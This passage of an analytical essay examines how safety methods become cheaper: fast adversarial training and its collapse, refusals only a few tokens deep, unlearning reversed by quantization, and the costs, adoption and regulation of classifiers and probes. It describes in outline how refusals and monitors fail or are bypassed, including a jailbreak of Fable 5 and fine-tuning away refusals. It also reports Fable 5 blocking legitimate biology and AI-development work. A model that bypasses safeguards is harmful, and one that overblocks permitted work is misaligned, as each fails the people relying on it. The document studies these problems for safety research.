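De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues matched GradAlign's protection with a third of the computation in *Make Some Noise* (2022). They added random noise of up to twice the attacker's limit and did not trim the altered pictures back to that limit. These pictures differ more from the originals than those in Wong and colleagues' method, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that smaller changes prevent the collapse.

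In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) checked models every ten batches of pictures instead of once per pass, and found that even a successful run could collapse briefly and recover within a few batches. Recovery was unreliable in longer training, and all 25 of their long runs collapsed by the 70th pass. To repair a collapse, they test the model regularly with PGD and switch to PGD training for the next 20 batches if robust accuracy drops by more than ten points.

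More recent explanations concern what the model has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a collapsed model as having lost the features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor. The one-step attack starts adding a pattern that reveals the picture's class, and the model learns to rely on it. One of their collapsed models scored 76.6% against its training attack and 0% against every stronger attack they tried.

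Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, instead tracked the model's parameters. Moving from a running average of the parameters to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore did little to push the model back. The running average stayed robust, so Pan resets the model to it whenever robust accuracy on held-out pictures falls more than eight points below its best.

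The result depends on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one pass later, when the damage had already affected the average, and final robust accuracy was 7.9%.

These explanations may all be partly right, because they describe different aspects of the same event. Developers can't use any of them to reliably predict which run will collapse, so they still need to test.

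### Where fast training stands in 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 training methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. Its main test was AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results, including those for three other one-step methods, LIET, NuAT and SSAT.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Minutes |
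|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with averaged parameters | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 |
| SSAT | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 |

LIET took 37% of the slow method's time, and its protection was half a point lower. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with larger pictures and more classes, it took 40% of the time and was slightly more robust than the slow method. The time saving is real but much smaller than it appeared in the first comparison in 2020.

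Some of the other one-step methods did less well. SSAT was only three points worse than the slow method against 50-step PGD, but 12 points worse against AutoAttack. On a 100-class dataset, NuAT's robust accuracy fell to 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for the slow method. GradAlign took longer than the slow method on Tiny ImageNet, so its repair added more time than one-step training had saved.

Pan's resetting method averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took about an hour per run, compared with two hours for multi-step training. It was more robust than multi-step training on the two harder datasets. None of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but with so few runs the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%. Even the best of these small classifiers mislabels about half of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack.

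### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Language models can also learn a shortcut from safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training, and found that the training had mainly changed how the models began their answers. In a test with harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time.

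Even a model without safety training will usually continue safely once its answer begins with a refusal, because text that starts with a refusal normally continues that way. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the opening of its answers. The rest of a harmful answer remains almost as likely as before, so the training does little to stop an answer that opens without a refusal.

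Ordinary training does little to prevent this shortcut, even though nobody chose it to save money. People who write example answers do not normally start to help with a dangerous request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the start of a harmful answer, so the reward model cannot penalise what would come next. A standard safety test also misses the problem if it only asks a question and lets the model begin the answer in its usual way.

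Qi and colleagues made a model more resistant to several kinds of attack by adding training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

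Retraining a large model to remove a copyrighted book or someone's private details would be extremely expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer fine-tunes the finished model to stop reproducing the material. The developer usually keeps the changes small so that the model remains useful for everything else.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that were supposed to have lost specific knowledge, both before and after quantization, which companies commonly use to make a model cheaper to run. The models retained an average of 21% of that knowledge before quantization and 83% after the researchers reduced each parameter to four bits, which allows only 16 values.

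The knowledge comes back because of rounding:

stored value = step × round(parameter / step)

Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and unlearning changes a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. With eight bits, the step would be 16 times smaller and the values would stay different. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that a change of less than half a step often disappears this way. If this happens to enough parameters, the compressed model is nearly the same as one that never went through unlearning.

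Larger changes survive rounding better but can damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by changing only the parts of the model most closely tied to the unwanted material, though the result depended heavily on the settings.

Researchers now test for this problem. The unlearning method in *KUDA* (2026) still largely worked at eight and four bits, although the four-bit models were somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results, but they are much better than the early failures. After four-bit compression, the model's score for remembered facts rose by nine points on news articles and fell by five on books.

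### How to judge a cheaper version

In each of these cases, the developer's usual test had the same weakness as the training. Testing with one-step attacks could not reveal that a model had learned to resist only those attacks, and developers who tested a model before compressing it could not see what rounding would undo. DPO has a related problem, since its loss can improve while the model becomes more likely to answer dangerous requests.

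*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that several layers of protection help much less if they all fail under the same conditions. The same reasoning applies to a training method and its test. Suppose a cheap training method fails in 10% of runs and the test misses 10% of failures. If these errors are unrelated, 1% of runs fail unnoticed. If the test has the same blind spot as the training, it may miss every failure, in which case 10% of runs fail unnoticed.

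A practical rule is to compare the costs of versions that give equal protection, test them with a stronger method than the one used in training, and test again after every change.

A developer can compare costs at equal protection by setting a safety target, as Canale did, and measuring what each method costs to reach it. With a target of 45% robust accuracy, the apparent 400-fold saving from one-step training shrank to less than threefold.

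The test has to be much stronger than the attack used in training. Pan found that a ten-step attack could easily break a model that had 86% robust accuracy against a three-step attack. In another run, the regular ten-step check on held-out pictures missed a collapse that the final test exposed. Developers of language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and the AI judges that score many attacks are unreliable, so developers need to use several kinds of attack and have people check some of the results.

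Small changes can remove the protection. One-step training failed when the step size grew from 10 to 16, when the attacker's limit rose from 9 to 10, and when training ran longer. A probe can also become unreliable after an update to the model it monitors. The developer therefore needs to test the exact version that people will use, including any compression.

### Does the testing erase the saving?

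We can estimate the computation used to train Wong and colleagues' classifiers by counting each time the program processes a picture for an attack step or a training update. One-step training processed 50,000 pictures twice in each of 30 passes, for a total of 3 million computations. The seven-step method processed the same number of pictures eight times in each of 40 passes, for a total of 16 million.

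The final test attacked 10,000 pictures with 50 steps from each of ten starts. This takes up to 5 million computations, more than the fast method's one-step training. But the slow method needs the same test, so the fast method still takes less than half as much computation in total, 8 million compared with 21 million.

Checks during training take much less computation. Wong and colleagues found that they could detect a collapse by running a five-step attack on a single batch of 128 pictures after each pass through the training data, which adds less than 1% to the computation. Pan and Yao's more thorough check uses ten steps on 1,000 pictures and adds about 10% to the computation of basic one-step training.

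These checks can also preserve the time saved. Without resets, two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. If half of all runs fail, a developer needs two on average to get one good model. That takes about 2.1 hours, which is no faster than multi-step training. With regular checks and resets, one run of about an hour is usually enough.

For language models, repeating an automated test after compression is cheap, but human red-teaming can cost more than a small developer saves by compressing a safeguard. At $200 an hour, a round of red-teaming that takes 1,700 hours, as it did for Anthropic's final classifiers, would cost $340,000. A company that spends $100 million a year on running its model would save $23 million by cutting a safeguard's overhead from 24% to 1%, so the test is worth the money. A company that spends $1 million would save only $230,000. It could use a safeguard that someone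 else had already tested, but would still have to check that the safeguard works with its own model.

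## How much of the saving is owed to safety research?

A safety method can become cheaper without any safety research. New chips do more calculation for the same money, new general-purpose models achieve more with the same amount of calculation, and engineers find faster ways to run existing programs. Developers would get these savings anyway, so the case for funding research on cheaper safety methods depends on how much more that research saves.

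Published figures give a rough split of the saving between safety research and other causes for three methods. The savings multiply, so a method that becomes three times cheaper for one reason and twice as cheap for another ends up six times cheaper.

| Saving | Better models, chips and engineering | Ideas from safety research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, from the exchange classifier to the final system | 3-fold | 14-fold | 43-fold |
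| Adversarial training, as first compared | 72-fold | 5.7-fold | About 410-fold |
| Adversarial training, at 45% robust accuracy | 284-fold | 2.8-fold | About 780-fold |
| One preference label, from a person in 2023 to an AI in 2025 | 208-fold | 11-fold | About 2,300-fold |

### Splitting the saving in Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues cut costs 5.4-fold by moving from the exchange classifier to the cascade. A newer model and better engineering account for a factor of three, which leaves 1.8 for the cascade itself. Probes cut costs a further eightfold, so the cascade and probes together made the system about 14 times cheaper, far more than the threefold saving from general progress.

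The figure of 1.8 is approximate. The cost formula for cascades implies that this one should be 2.3 times cheaper than running its second stage on everything, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Counting units of computation instead of multiples would be misleading, because the number of units each improvement saves depends on which came first, while the multiples are the same in either order. Suppose the exchange classifier uses 150 units. The newer model and engineering cut this to 50, saving 100 units, and the cascade and probes save another 46.5, so general progress seems to account for most of the saving. But if the cascade and probes had come first, they would have saved about 140 units, leaving only seven for the newer model and engineering to save.

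Cheaper chips lower a classifier's dollar cost but not its overhead, because they also make the model it guards cheaper. If both costs halve, an overhead of 24% stays at 24%. Better small models can reduce the overhead, because a developer can then guard the same large model with a smaller classifier.

### A contest that sped up adversarial training

Most of the time saved in adversarial training came from techniques unrelated to attacks. Wong and colleagues took their two general speed-ups from the best entries in DAWNBench, a public competition to train ordinary classifiers quickly and cheaply, and applied them to several kinds of adversarial training.

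| Training method | Passes through the data | Seconds per pass | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seven-step method | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Original "free" method | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Seven-step method with the contest techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| "Free" method with the contest techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| One-step method with the contest techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The last three rows show the time each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy. The one-step method was four times faster per pass than the seven-step method but needed about 50% more passes, so it was 2.8 times faster overall. Wong and colleagues timed everything on their own hardware, so better chips explain none of the difference. But the original seven-step method used a different network, which probably accounts for part of the 284-fold saving credited to general progress.

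The earlier "free" method, from 2019, uses one calculation both to alter the picture and to update the model, which made it seven times faster than the original seven-step method. Once both methods had the contest techniques, they took almost exactly the same time. A research idea can therefore look valuable only because it was compared with an old, slow baseline.

### Why AI labels kept getting cheaper

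The idea of replacing human labels with AI labels came from safety research. By the 2023 estimate, it cut the price of a label from 67 cents to 6, an 11-fold saving. Most of the later fall in price came from the general market for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that matching GPT-4's score on a test of general knowledge cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.18 in February 2025. If the price of a label fell by the same factor of 208, a six-cent label would now cost about 0.03 cents. This is a rough estimate, because a model can match GPT-4 on a knowledge test and still be worse at labelling.

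The original idea saved 61 of the 67 cents, so later cuts in model prices could save at most the other six. But the idea would have been useless without a model good enough to judge answers, which nobody had in 2017. Because the 11-fold saving needed both, there is no principled way to divide the credit between them.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines why AI prices fall. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score on tests of science and mathematics fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Part of this came from competition, as companies accepted smaller profits. To reduce that effect, the researchers looked at open models, which sellers have little room to overcharge for because any company can run and sell them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining factor of about three a year to better algorithms.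 If prices fall ninefold in a year, for example, algorithms would account for a factor of three, and competition and hardware together for another three.

These algorithms mostly come from companies that want to sell cheaper products, so little of the saving is owed to safety research. The size of the saving is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of a related trend, the falling computation needed to train a model, could change almost tenfold under different assumptions.

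Using more recent data, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that prices fall even faster, by 13-fold a year. The price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. A safety method that needs the newest model may therefore become much cheaper within months, even if nobody improves the method.

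### From first idea to use

| Idea | First published | Use for safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 2001, to find faces in pictures | 2025, to screen conversations | 24 years |
| Linear probe | 2016, to study the layers of a network | 2026, to monitor for misuse | 10 years |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | 2017, to teach goals that are hard to write down | 2022, to train InstructGPT | 5 years |

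The first two ideas came from outside safety research. Paul Viola and Michael Jones built their face detector as a cascade so that it could quickly rule out most of a picture and analyze in detail only the parts that might contain a face. Companies also had a commercial reason to develop similar systems for language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite several that save money by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one.

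Safety researchers still had to make these ideas work against people trying to defeat them. Anthropic's probes let through the most attacks when the researchers removed both the smoothing and the loss function they had developed for monitoring. The bounty programmes also tested whether the savings weakened protection, which a company that only wanted a cheaper classifier might not have checked.

The gaps in the table are long because nobody needed to screen millions of chatbot conversations in 2001 or 2016, not because developers were slow to use good ideas. Once screening became an expensive problem, developers took about a year to adapt linear probes, a nine-year-old idea. Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. Later that year, it reported that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation.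 It tested the final system on real traffic in December 2025, and Kramár and colleagues described Google's probes the next month.

One-step adversarial training is a better example of an avoidable delay. Researchers had tried starting from a random change in 2017, but with a more restricted start and a different step size. Their models failed against strong attacks. Wong and colleagues succeeded in 2020 largely by changing these settings. They did not need a new kind of chip or a more capable model, so someone could probably have found the same saving three years earlier.

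Human-feedback training needed better language models than existed in 2017. OpenAI tried the method on language models that year, with unpromising results, and finished its first such project in 2019. Safety motivated the work, but the method also made the models more useful to customers, so a company with no interest in safety would have had a reason to develop it eventually.

### Starting early or waiting

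The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gave reasons for and against doing such work early. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will solve it. Early researchers may work on the wrong problem, solve one that others would have solved anyway, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

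The history of cheaper safety methods supports parts of this argument. Fast adversarial training was developed on small images and does not transfer directly to chatbots. Sparse autoencoders trained for one model are of little use for the next. Tools have also improved. When researchers first described probes, the automated search that Google later used to design them would have been impossible.

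Ord also gives reasons to start early. Some work changes the direction of a field, trains people or attracts more researchers, and its benefits grow with time. Other work has what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin, however many people are working on it. Anthropic's classifiers are a small example, because human attacks on one version revealed the weaknesses that the next had to fix. Ord was least certain about serial depth as a reason to start early, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

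AI may shorten these stages without removing them. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series argues that limits on parallel work could slow AI development even after AI has automated the research.

In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade, which is now over, mainly on building the field and choosing its direction, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later. In *Broad Timelines*, a more recent essay, he gives 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to transform the world, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. He argues against waiting for this uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't clear until it is too late. He would hedge against an early arrival while continuing work that takes years to produce results, such as foundational research. For safety costs, this suggests funding both quick improvements to current safeguards and basic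 work on the methods that are still expensive.

The closest thing to a test of Ord's argument is a dispute about human-feedback training. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano, who led the 2017 work, says the objection he finds most compelling is that "you could have just waited". Much of the research meant to build on human feedback, such as debate, did not work well until models were larger than GPT-3. Christiano had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than that research turned out to need.

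Christiano still thought the work was worth doing, and that others would have developed human-feedback training sooner or later. A critic in the same discussion doubted that it would have happened so soon, because no other laboratory focused on building more capable AI had set up a similar training system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The critic also thought the method had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and so sped up the race to build powerful AI. If so, the research did harm that a calculation of computing time would not include.

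### A break-even example

The money that research saves depends on how long developers would otherwise have waited:

saving = overhead removed × yearly inference spending × years gained

The company in the earlier example spends $100 million a year on inference and saves $23 million a year when a safeguard's overhead falls from 24% to 1%. Suppose the research project behind that saving cost $20 million. All these numbers are invented. The table counts savings over five years and ignores interest.

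| What would have happened without the project | Saving due to the project | Saving minus research cost | Yearly inference spending needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overhead would have stayed at 24% | $115 million | $95 million | $17 million |
| The same saving would have come two years later | $46 million | $26 million | $43 million |
| Better models would have cut the overhead to 8% immediately, and the rest of the saving would have come two years later | $14 million | −$6 million | $143 million |

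In the last row, the project gets credit for reducing overhead by only seven percentage points for only two years, so the company would do better to wait. The technical result is the same in all three rows, and only the assumption about what would have happened without the project differs.

This assumption matters even more if spending grows. If the company's inference spending stayed the same, the first two years would provide 40% of the five-year saving. If spending doubled every year, those two years would provide only 10%, because most of the spending would come later, when the cheaper method would have existed anyway.

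The largest developers spend so much that the research can pay for itself even under the least favourable assumption. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If just a tenth of that went on inference that needed the safeguard, that inference would cost about $4 billion a year, and the project in the last row would save $560 million. Small companies cannot justify funding the research alone, but they can benefit if someone else publishes it. A public funder should therefore count the inference spending of every company likely to use the result.

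The formula measures only money. A company that refuses a safeguard with a 24% overhead but accepts one with a 1% overhead pays slightly more than before. It gains two extra years of protection, which could be worth far more than the computing bill if the safeguard stops even one serious attack.

### The projects that failed

All of these calculations start from projects that worked. Wong and colleagues note that many other researchers had tried one-step adversarial training and failed. The 6.3 minutes that the successful version needed don't include the time and computing power spent on those attempts. Companies have even less reason to publish a classifier that turned out too weak or too slow.

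A funder also pays for the projects that fail. If one project in five succeeds and each costs $20 million, a success costs $100 million on average. In the example where the saving would have come two years later anyway, the company would then lose $54 million instead of gaining $26 million. It would break even only if it spent at least $217 million a year on inference.

Some published successes also turn out to be failures. Many defences against altered images looked strong in their original papers, but researchers later broke them, and a cheaper method that stops no attacks saves nothing. The three methods compared here are a favourable sample, chosen because their costs fell and researchers published the figures. By contrast, years of work on formal verification have not produced a way to verify a leading language model at any price.

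## Do developers adopt a safety method once it is cheap?

Developers sometimes adopt a safety method once it is cheap, but low cost is rarely the only reason. Google put probes into Gemini after its researchers showed that probes cost little. Anthropic started using classifiers while they were still expensive, and OpenAI held back a text watermark even though such watermarks cost almost nothing to run. Even a free monitor may give little protection when people can run the model on their own computers.

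### What the companies did, and when

| Date | Developer and safeguard | Cost | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | "Moderate" overhead | The model might be dangerous enough to need them |
| By October 2025 | OpenAI: Safety Reasoner, in several products | Up to 16% of total compute in some launches | It can apply new rules quickly |
| By January 2026 | Google: probes against cyberattacks, in Gemini | Almost no computing | They were about as accurate as a far more expensive monitor |
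| February 2026 | Anthropic: probes against cyberattacks | Some obstruction of legitimate security work | To manage the risk of misuse |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: much broader classifiers, on Claude Fable 5 | Many harmless requests blocked | It could release the model sooner |

In 2025, Anthropic turned on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 without waiting for them to become cheap. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed commitments, rules out releasing a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was that dangerous. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that it wanted to have the classifiers ready before a model definitely needed them and to start improving them.

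Eight months later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the first version's overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The two accounts are compatible because the classifiers at first guarded only Anthropic's most capable model and covered only biological weapons. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without them, because its test results were further from the danger threshold. The overhead and refusals may have affected how widely Anthropic could use the method, but they did not stop the company from using it.

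The date when Anthropic switched to the cheap version is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring real conversations without blocking any. They also write that the system guards that model, but don't say when it began blocking requests.

Google's decision to use probes in Gemini is the best evidence that lower cost leads to adoption. Kramár and colleagues say their findings about cheaper probes informed that decision. However, this is only one case, described by people who helped develop the probes, and Google already had other safeguards against misuse.

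OpenAI was willing to use more compute for flexibility. It wrote that the advantages of monitors that reason about a written policy "sometimes more than justify the additional compute cost" and delay.

### When refusals cost more than computing

Computing expense was probably a minor drawback of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The company deliberately diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%, but professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work, including drug development.

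Six months before the release, Anthropic's cheap classifiers had refused only 0.05% of requests, but they covered a much narrower range of questions. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, so Anthropic wanted to block more. A safeguard can therefore inconvenience customers more as models become more capable, even as it gets cheaper to run.

Customers also object to safeguards they can't see. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for how Fable 5's safeguards restricted work on developing advanced language models. The company agreed to make these safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined them.

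Developers can refuse fewer legitimate requests by applying different safeguards to different customers. Since 2025, Anthropic has let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some classifiers. This helps legitimate researchers, but someone has to vet each organisation and watch for misuse.

A hypothetical company spends $100 million a year on inference and loses $15 million a year in sales because of refusals. With an overhead of 24%, the safeguard costs it $39 million a year. Cutting the overhead to 1% would reduce that to $16 million, nearly all of it in lost sales. At that point, a more precise classifier would save far more money than a faster one.

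Now suppose the company will not release a new model without the safeguard, and each month of delay costs it $20 million. Waiting two months for the cheap version would cost $40 million, while using the expensive version for those two months would cost $6.5 million. The company should therefore use the expensive version. But if it were willing to release the model without the safeguard, it could avoid both costs, at least until someone misused the model.

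Anthropic's own policy put it in this position, though the company can change that policy. Legal liability could have a similar effect by making a release without safeguards expensive. Anthropic gave two reasons in 2025 and neither was liability, but companies have little incentive to disclose that they fear being sued.

### Delay and engineering work

A monitor can also make users wait. Cunningham and colleagues noted in 2025 that a separate classifier checking an answer as the model writes it will always be at least one step behind, while a probe can produce its score as the model produces the next word. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and can still step in if it finds something unsafe. Anthropic also checks conversations later with slower, more accurate monitors, which cannot stop the original answer but can reveal jailbreaks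 that the faster classifiers missed.

Deploying a safety method can take substantial engineering work even when the method needs very little computation. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for helping to put probes into Gemini. At Anthropic, 14 of the 29 authors on the paper about the more efficient classifiers worked on the infrastructure for running them. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards against cyberattacks, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

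A small company may not be able to spare 14 engineers. Publishing a working program that it can install would probably do more to help it adopt the method than reducing the overhead from 1% to 0.5%.

### A cheap method that OpenAI held back

Text watermarks are a useful test because they require very little computing. A watermark slightly changes how a model chooses between likely next words, leaving a pattern that a reader should not notice but a program can detect, which helps people find out whether an AI wrote the text. Claude's watermark adds no tokens or delay and does not raise the price, according to InfoQ (2026).

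Companies nevertheless made different decisions about watermarking. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, as Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* recounts. By August 2024, OpenAI's watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but staff disagreed about whether to release them. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reports that some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. Anthropic announced its own watermark in August 2026 to comply with new European rules.

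OpenAI adds both signed metadata and a watermark to the images its products generate, so it is not opposed to marking AI-made material in general. But a student who wants to pass off an essay as their own can switch from a chatbot that marks its text to one that does not. Honest users may object as well. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude only to translate or tidy up their own writing could have it marked as AI-generated.

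Research on faster watermarks would not solve this problem, because the main drawback of adding a watermark is that a company might lose customers to rivals without one. That risk would be much smaller if every company added a watermark at the same time.

### Why a cheap monitor does little for an open-weight model

Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. This changes who decides whether to use a safeguard.

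When someone uses Claude through a website, the model and the classifier both run on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so the user cannot switch the classifier off. Someone who downloads a model runs it with their own software. They can choose not to install a separate classifier, and they can delete the extra calculation that a probe adds. Even a monitor with no overhead gives no protection against a person who doesn't run it.

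OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner on its own services, but anyone can download and modify its gpt-oss models. It also publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, a free monitor that applies a written policy, and leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the monitor's conclusions. A business that wants to protect its customers may use it, but an attacker has no reason to.

Many people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home, so they pay a hosting company that has the necessary chips. These hosts could run cheap monitors, but an attacker could still find just one host without a monitor or rent the chips directly.

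For open-weight models, methods that change the weights are more useful than monitors, because users download the protection along with the model. Refusal training changes the weights, but users can fine-tune a model to stop refusing. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text is harder to undo, and O'Brien and colleagues found that it cost little. A developer who wants to prevent misuse would therefore probably do better to spend money on filtering than on a cheaper monitor.

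Open-weight models also limit the protection that monitors provide elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that the same vulnerabilities could be found by several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

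Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless. But if its tests were right, blocking the technique on Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker, who could use Kimi K2.7 instead. Under government pressure, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming, even though it may have added very little protection.

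A monitor is much more valuable when the model it guards can do something that no open-weight model can. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, the monitor gives defenders six months to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a way to rate jailbreaks that takes this into account. A jailbreak would get a lower rating if people could already do the same thing with a weaker model.

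Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can also run it without its monitor. When Anthropic activated its classifiers in 2025, it also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The classifiers' effectiveness depends partly on these controls, but the overhead figures don't include them.

### Methods that pay for themselves

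An alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax, is a method that makes an AI system safer and also earns its developer more money, usually within about a year. Human-feedback training is the best-known example. People preferred the answers of models trained with it, so developers had a reason to use it whether or not they cared about safety.

Other methods might work the same way. Engineers could use interpretability tools to find faults in their products as well as to look for hidden dangers. A company selling a research assistant could have it break each question into small steps that users can check, which would make it easier to sell to customers who need accurate answers.

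The argument for looking for windfalls, meaning safety methods that are also profitable, is that companies already search for ways to make money, so they will adopt them without a law or an agreement with their rivals. But companies can adopt only the methods they know about. Start-ups often plan only a few months ahead, and companies that discover something useful tend to keep it secret. Safety researchers can help by looking for methods that take longer to develop and publishing them.

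One objection is that companies would have found these methods anyway, as Christiano believes of human-feedback training. This objection is strongest when the profit is easy to foresee, as with a cheaper way to run an existing classifier, and weaker when the method first requires years of unprofitable work, like the work researchers did between the first Atari experiments and InstructGPT.

A company can also take the profitable part of a method and leave out the rest. Customers want a model that follows instructions, but a model trained only to be helpful, like the one Bai and colleagues started with, also follows harmful ones. Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to stop Fable 5 from diverting questions about lab results and symptoms, but much less of one to catch the rare user trying to make a biological weapon, who may be a paying customer. Research on catching that user is less likely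 without people who care about safety. Even when the research makes the safeguard cheap, a developer still needs a reason other than sales to use it.

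## Can the law require a safety method once it is cheap?

A law can give companies a reason to use a safeguard that customers will not pay for. Such a law is easier to defend when the safeguard is cheap, because lawmakers, regulators and judges often weigh the cost of a precaution before requiring it. But as of December 2026, none of the main European or American AI rules specifically requires the classifiers or probes that research has made cheap. The EU's AI Act names only one technique for the most powerful models, red-teaming, which is getting more expensive.

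### How cost enters a legal standard

Some rules have to pass a cost-benefit review, in which officials compare what a rule would cost with the harm it would prevent. In the United States, a 1993 executive order told federal agencies to adopt a rule only if its benefits justified its costs. Applied to a single safeguard, the test is roughly:

require it if: reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the safeguard

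Suppose the company that spends $100 million a year on inference could use a safeguard to prevent a disaster that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $5 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth $5 million a year. With an overhead of 24%, it costs $24 million a year and fails the test, but with an overhead of 1%, it costs $1 million and passes.

The result depends just as much on the probability, which nobody knows. Even the expensive version passes if the chance is one in 100, and neither version passes if it is one in 10,000. Cheaper methods therefore help most when the cost falls so low that almost any plausible estimate of the danger would justify paying it.

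Judges use similar reasoning when someone sues over an accident. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios either, but Judge Learned Hand noted that a reliable set cost little. A court can therefore make a cheap safeguard a legal duty without a new law, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

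Other rules require the best available method, or one that reflects the state of the art. The US Clean Air Act bases its limits for new power stations on the best "adequately demonstrated" system for reducing pollution, taking cost into account. Earlier research probably matters most under this kind of rule, since a regulator needs evidence that a method works in practice at a known price. Anthropic's figures for the overhead, refusals and vulnerabilities of its classifiers are good examples. The drawback is that a company that demonstrates a better safeguard may create a new legal duty for itself, which gives it a reason not to disclose the safeguard.

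Many laws also apply a principle of proportionality, which spares small companies the heaviest duties. A cheaper method could let lawmakers extend a rule to more companies, but only if it lowers the costs that burden small companies most. A $340,000 round of red-teaming is 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 34% for one that earns $1 million. Lowering a classifier's overhead does not make that red-teaming cheaper.

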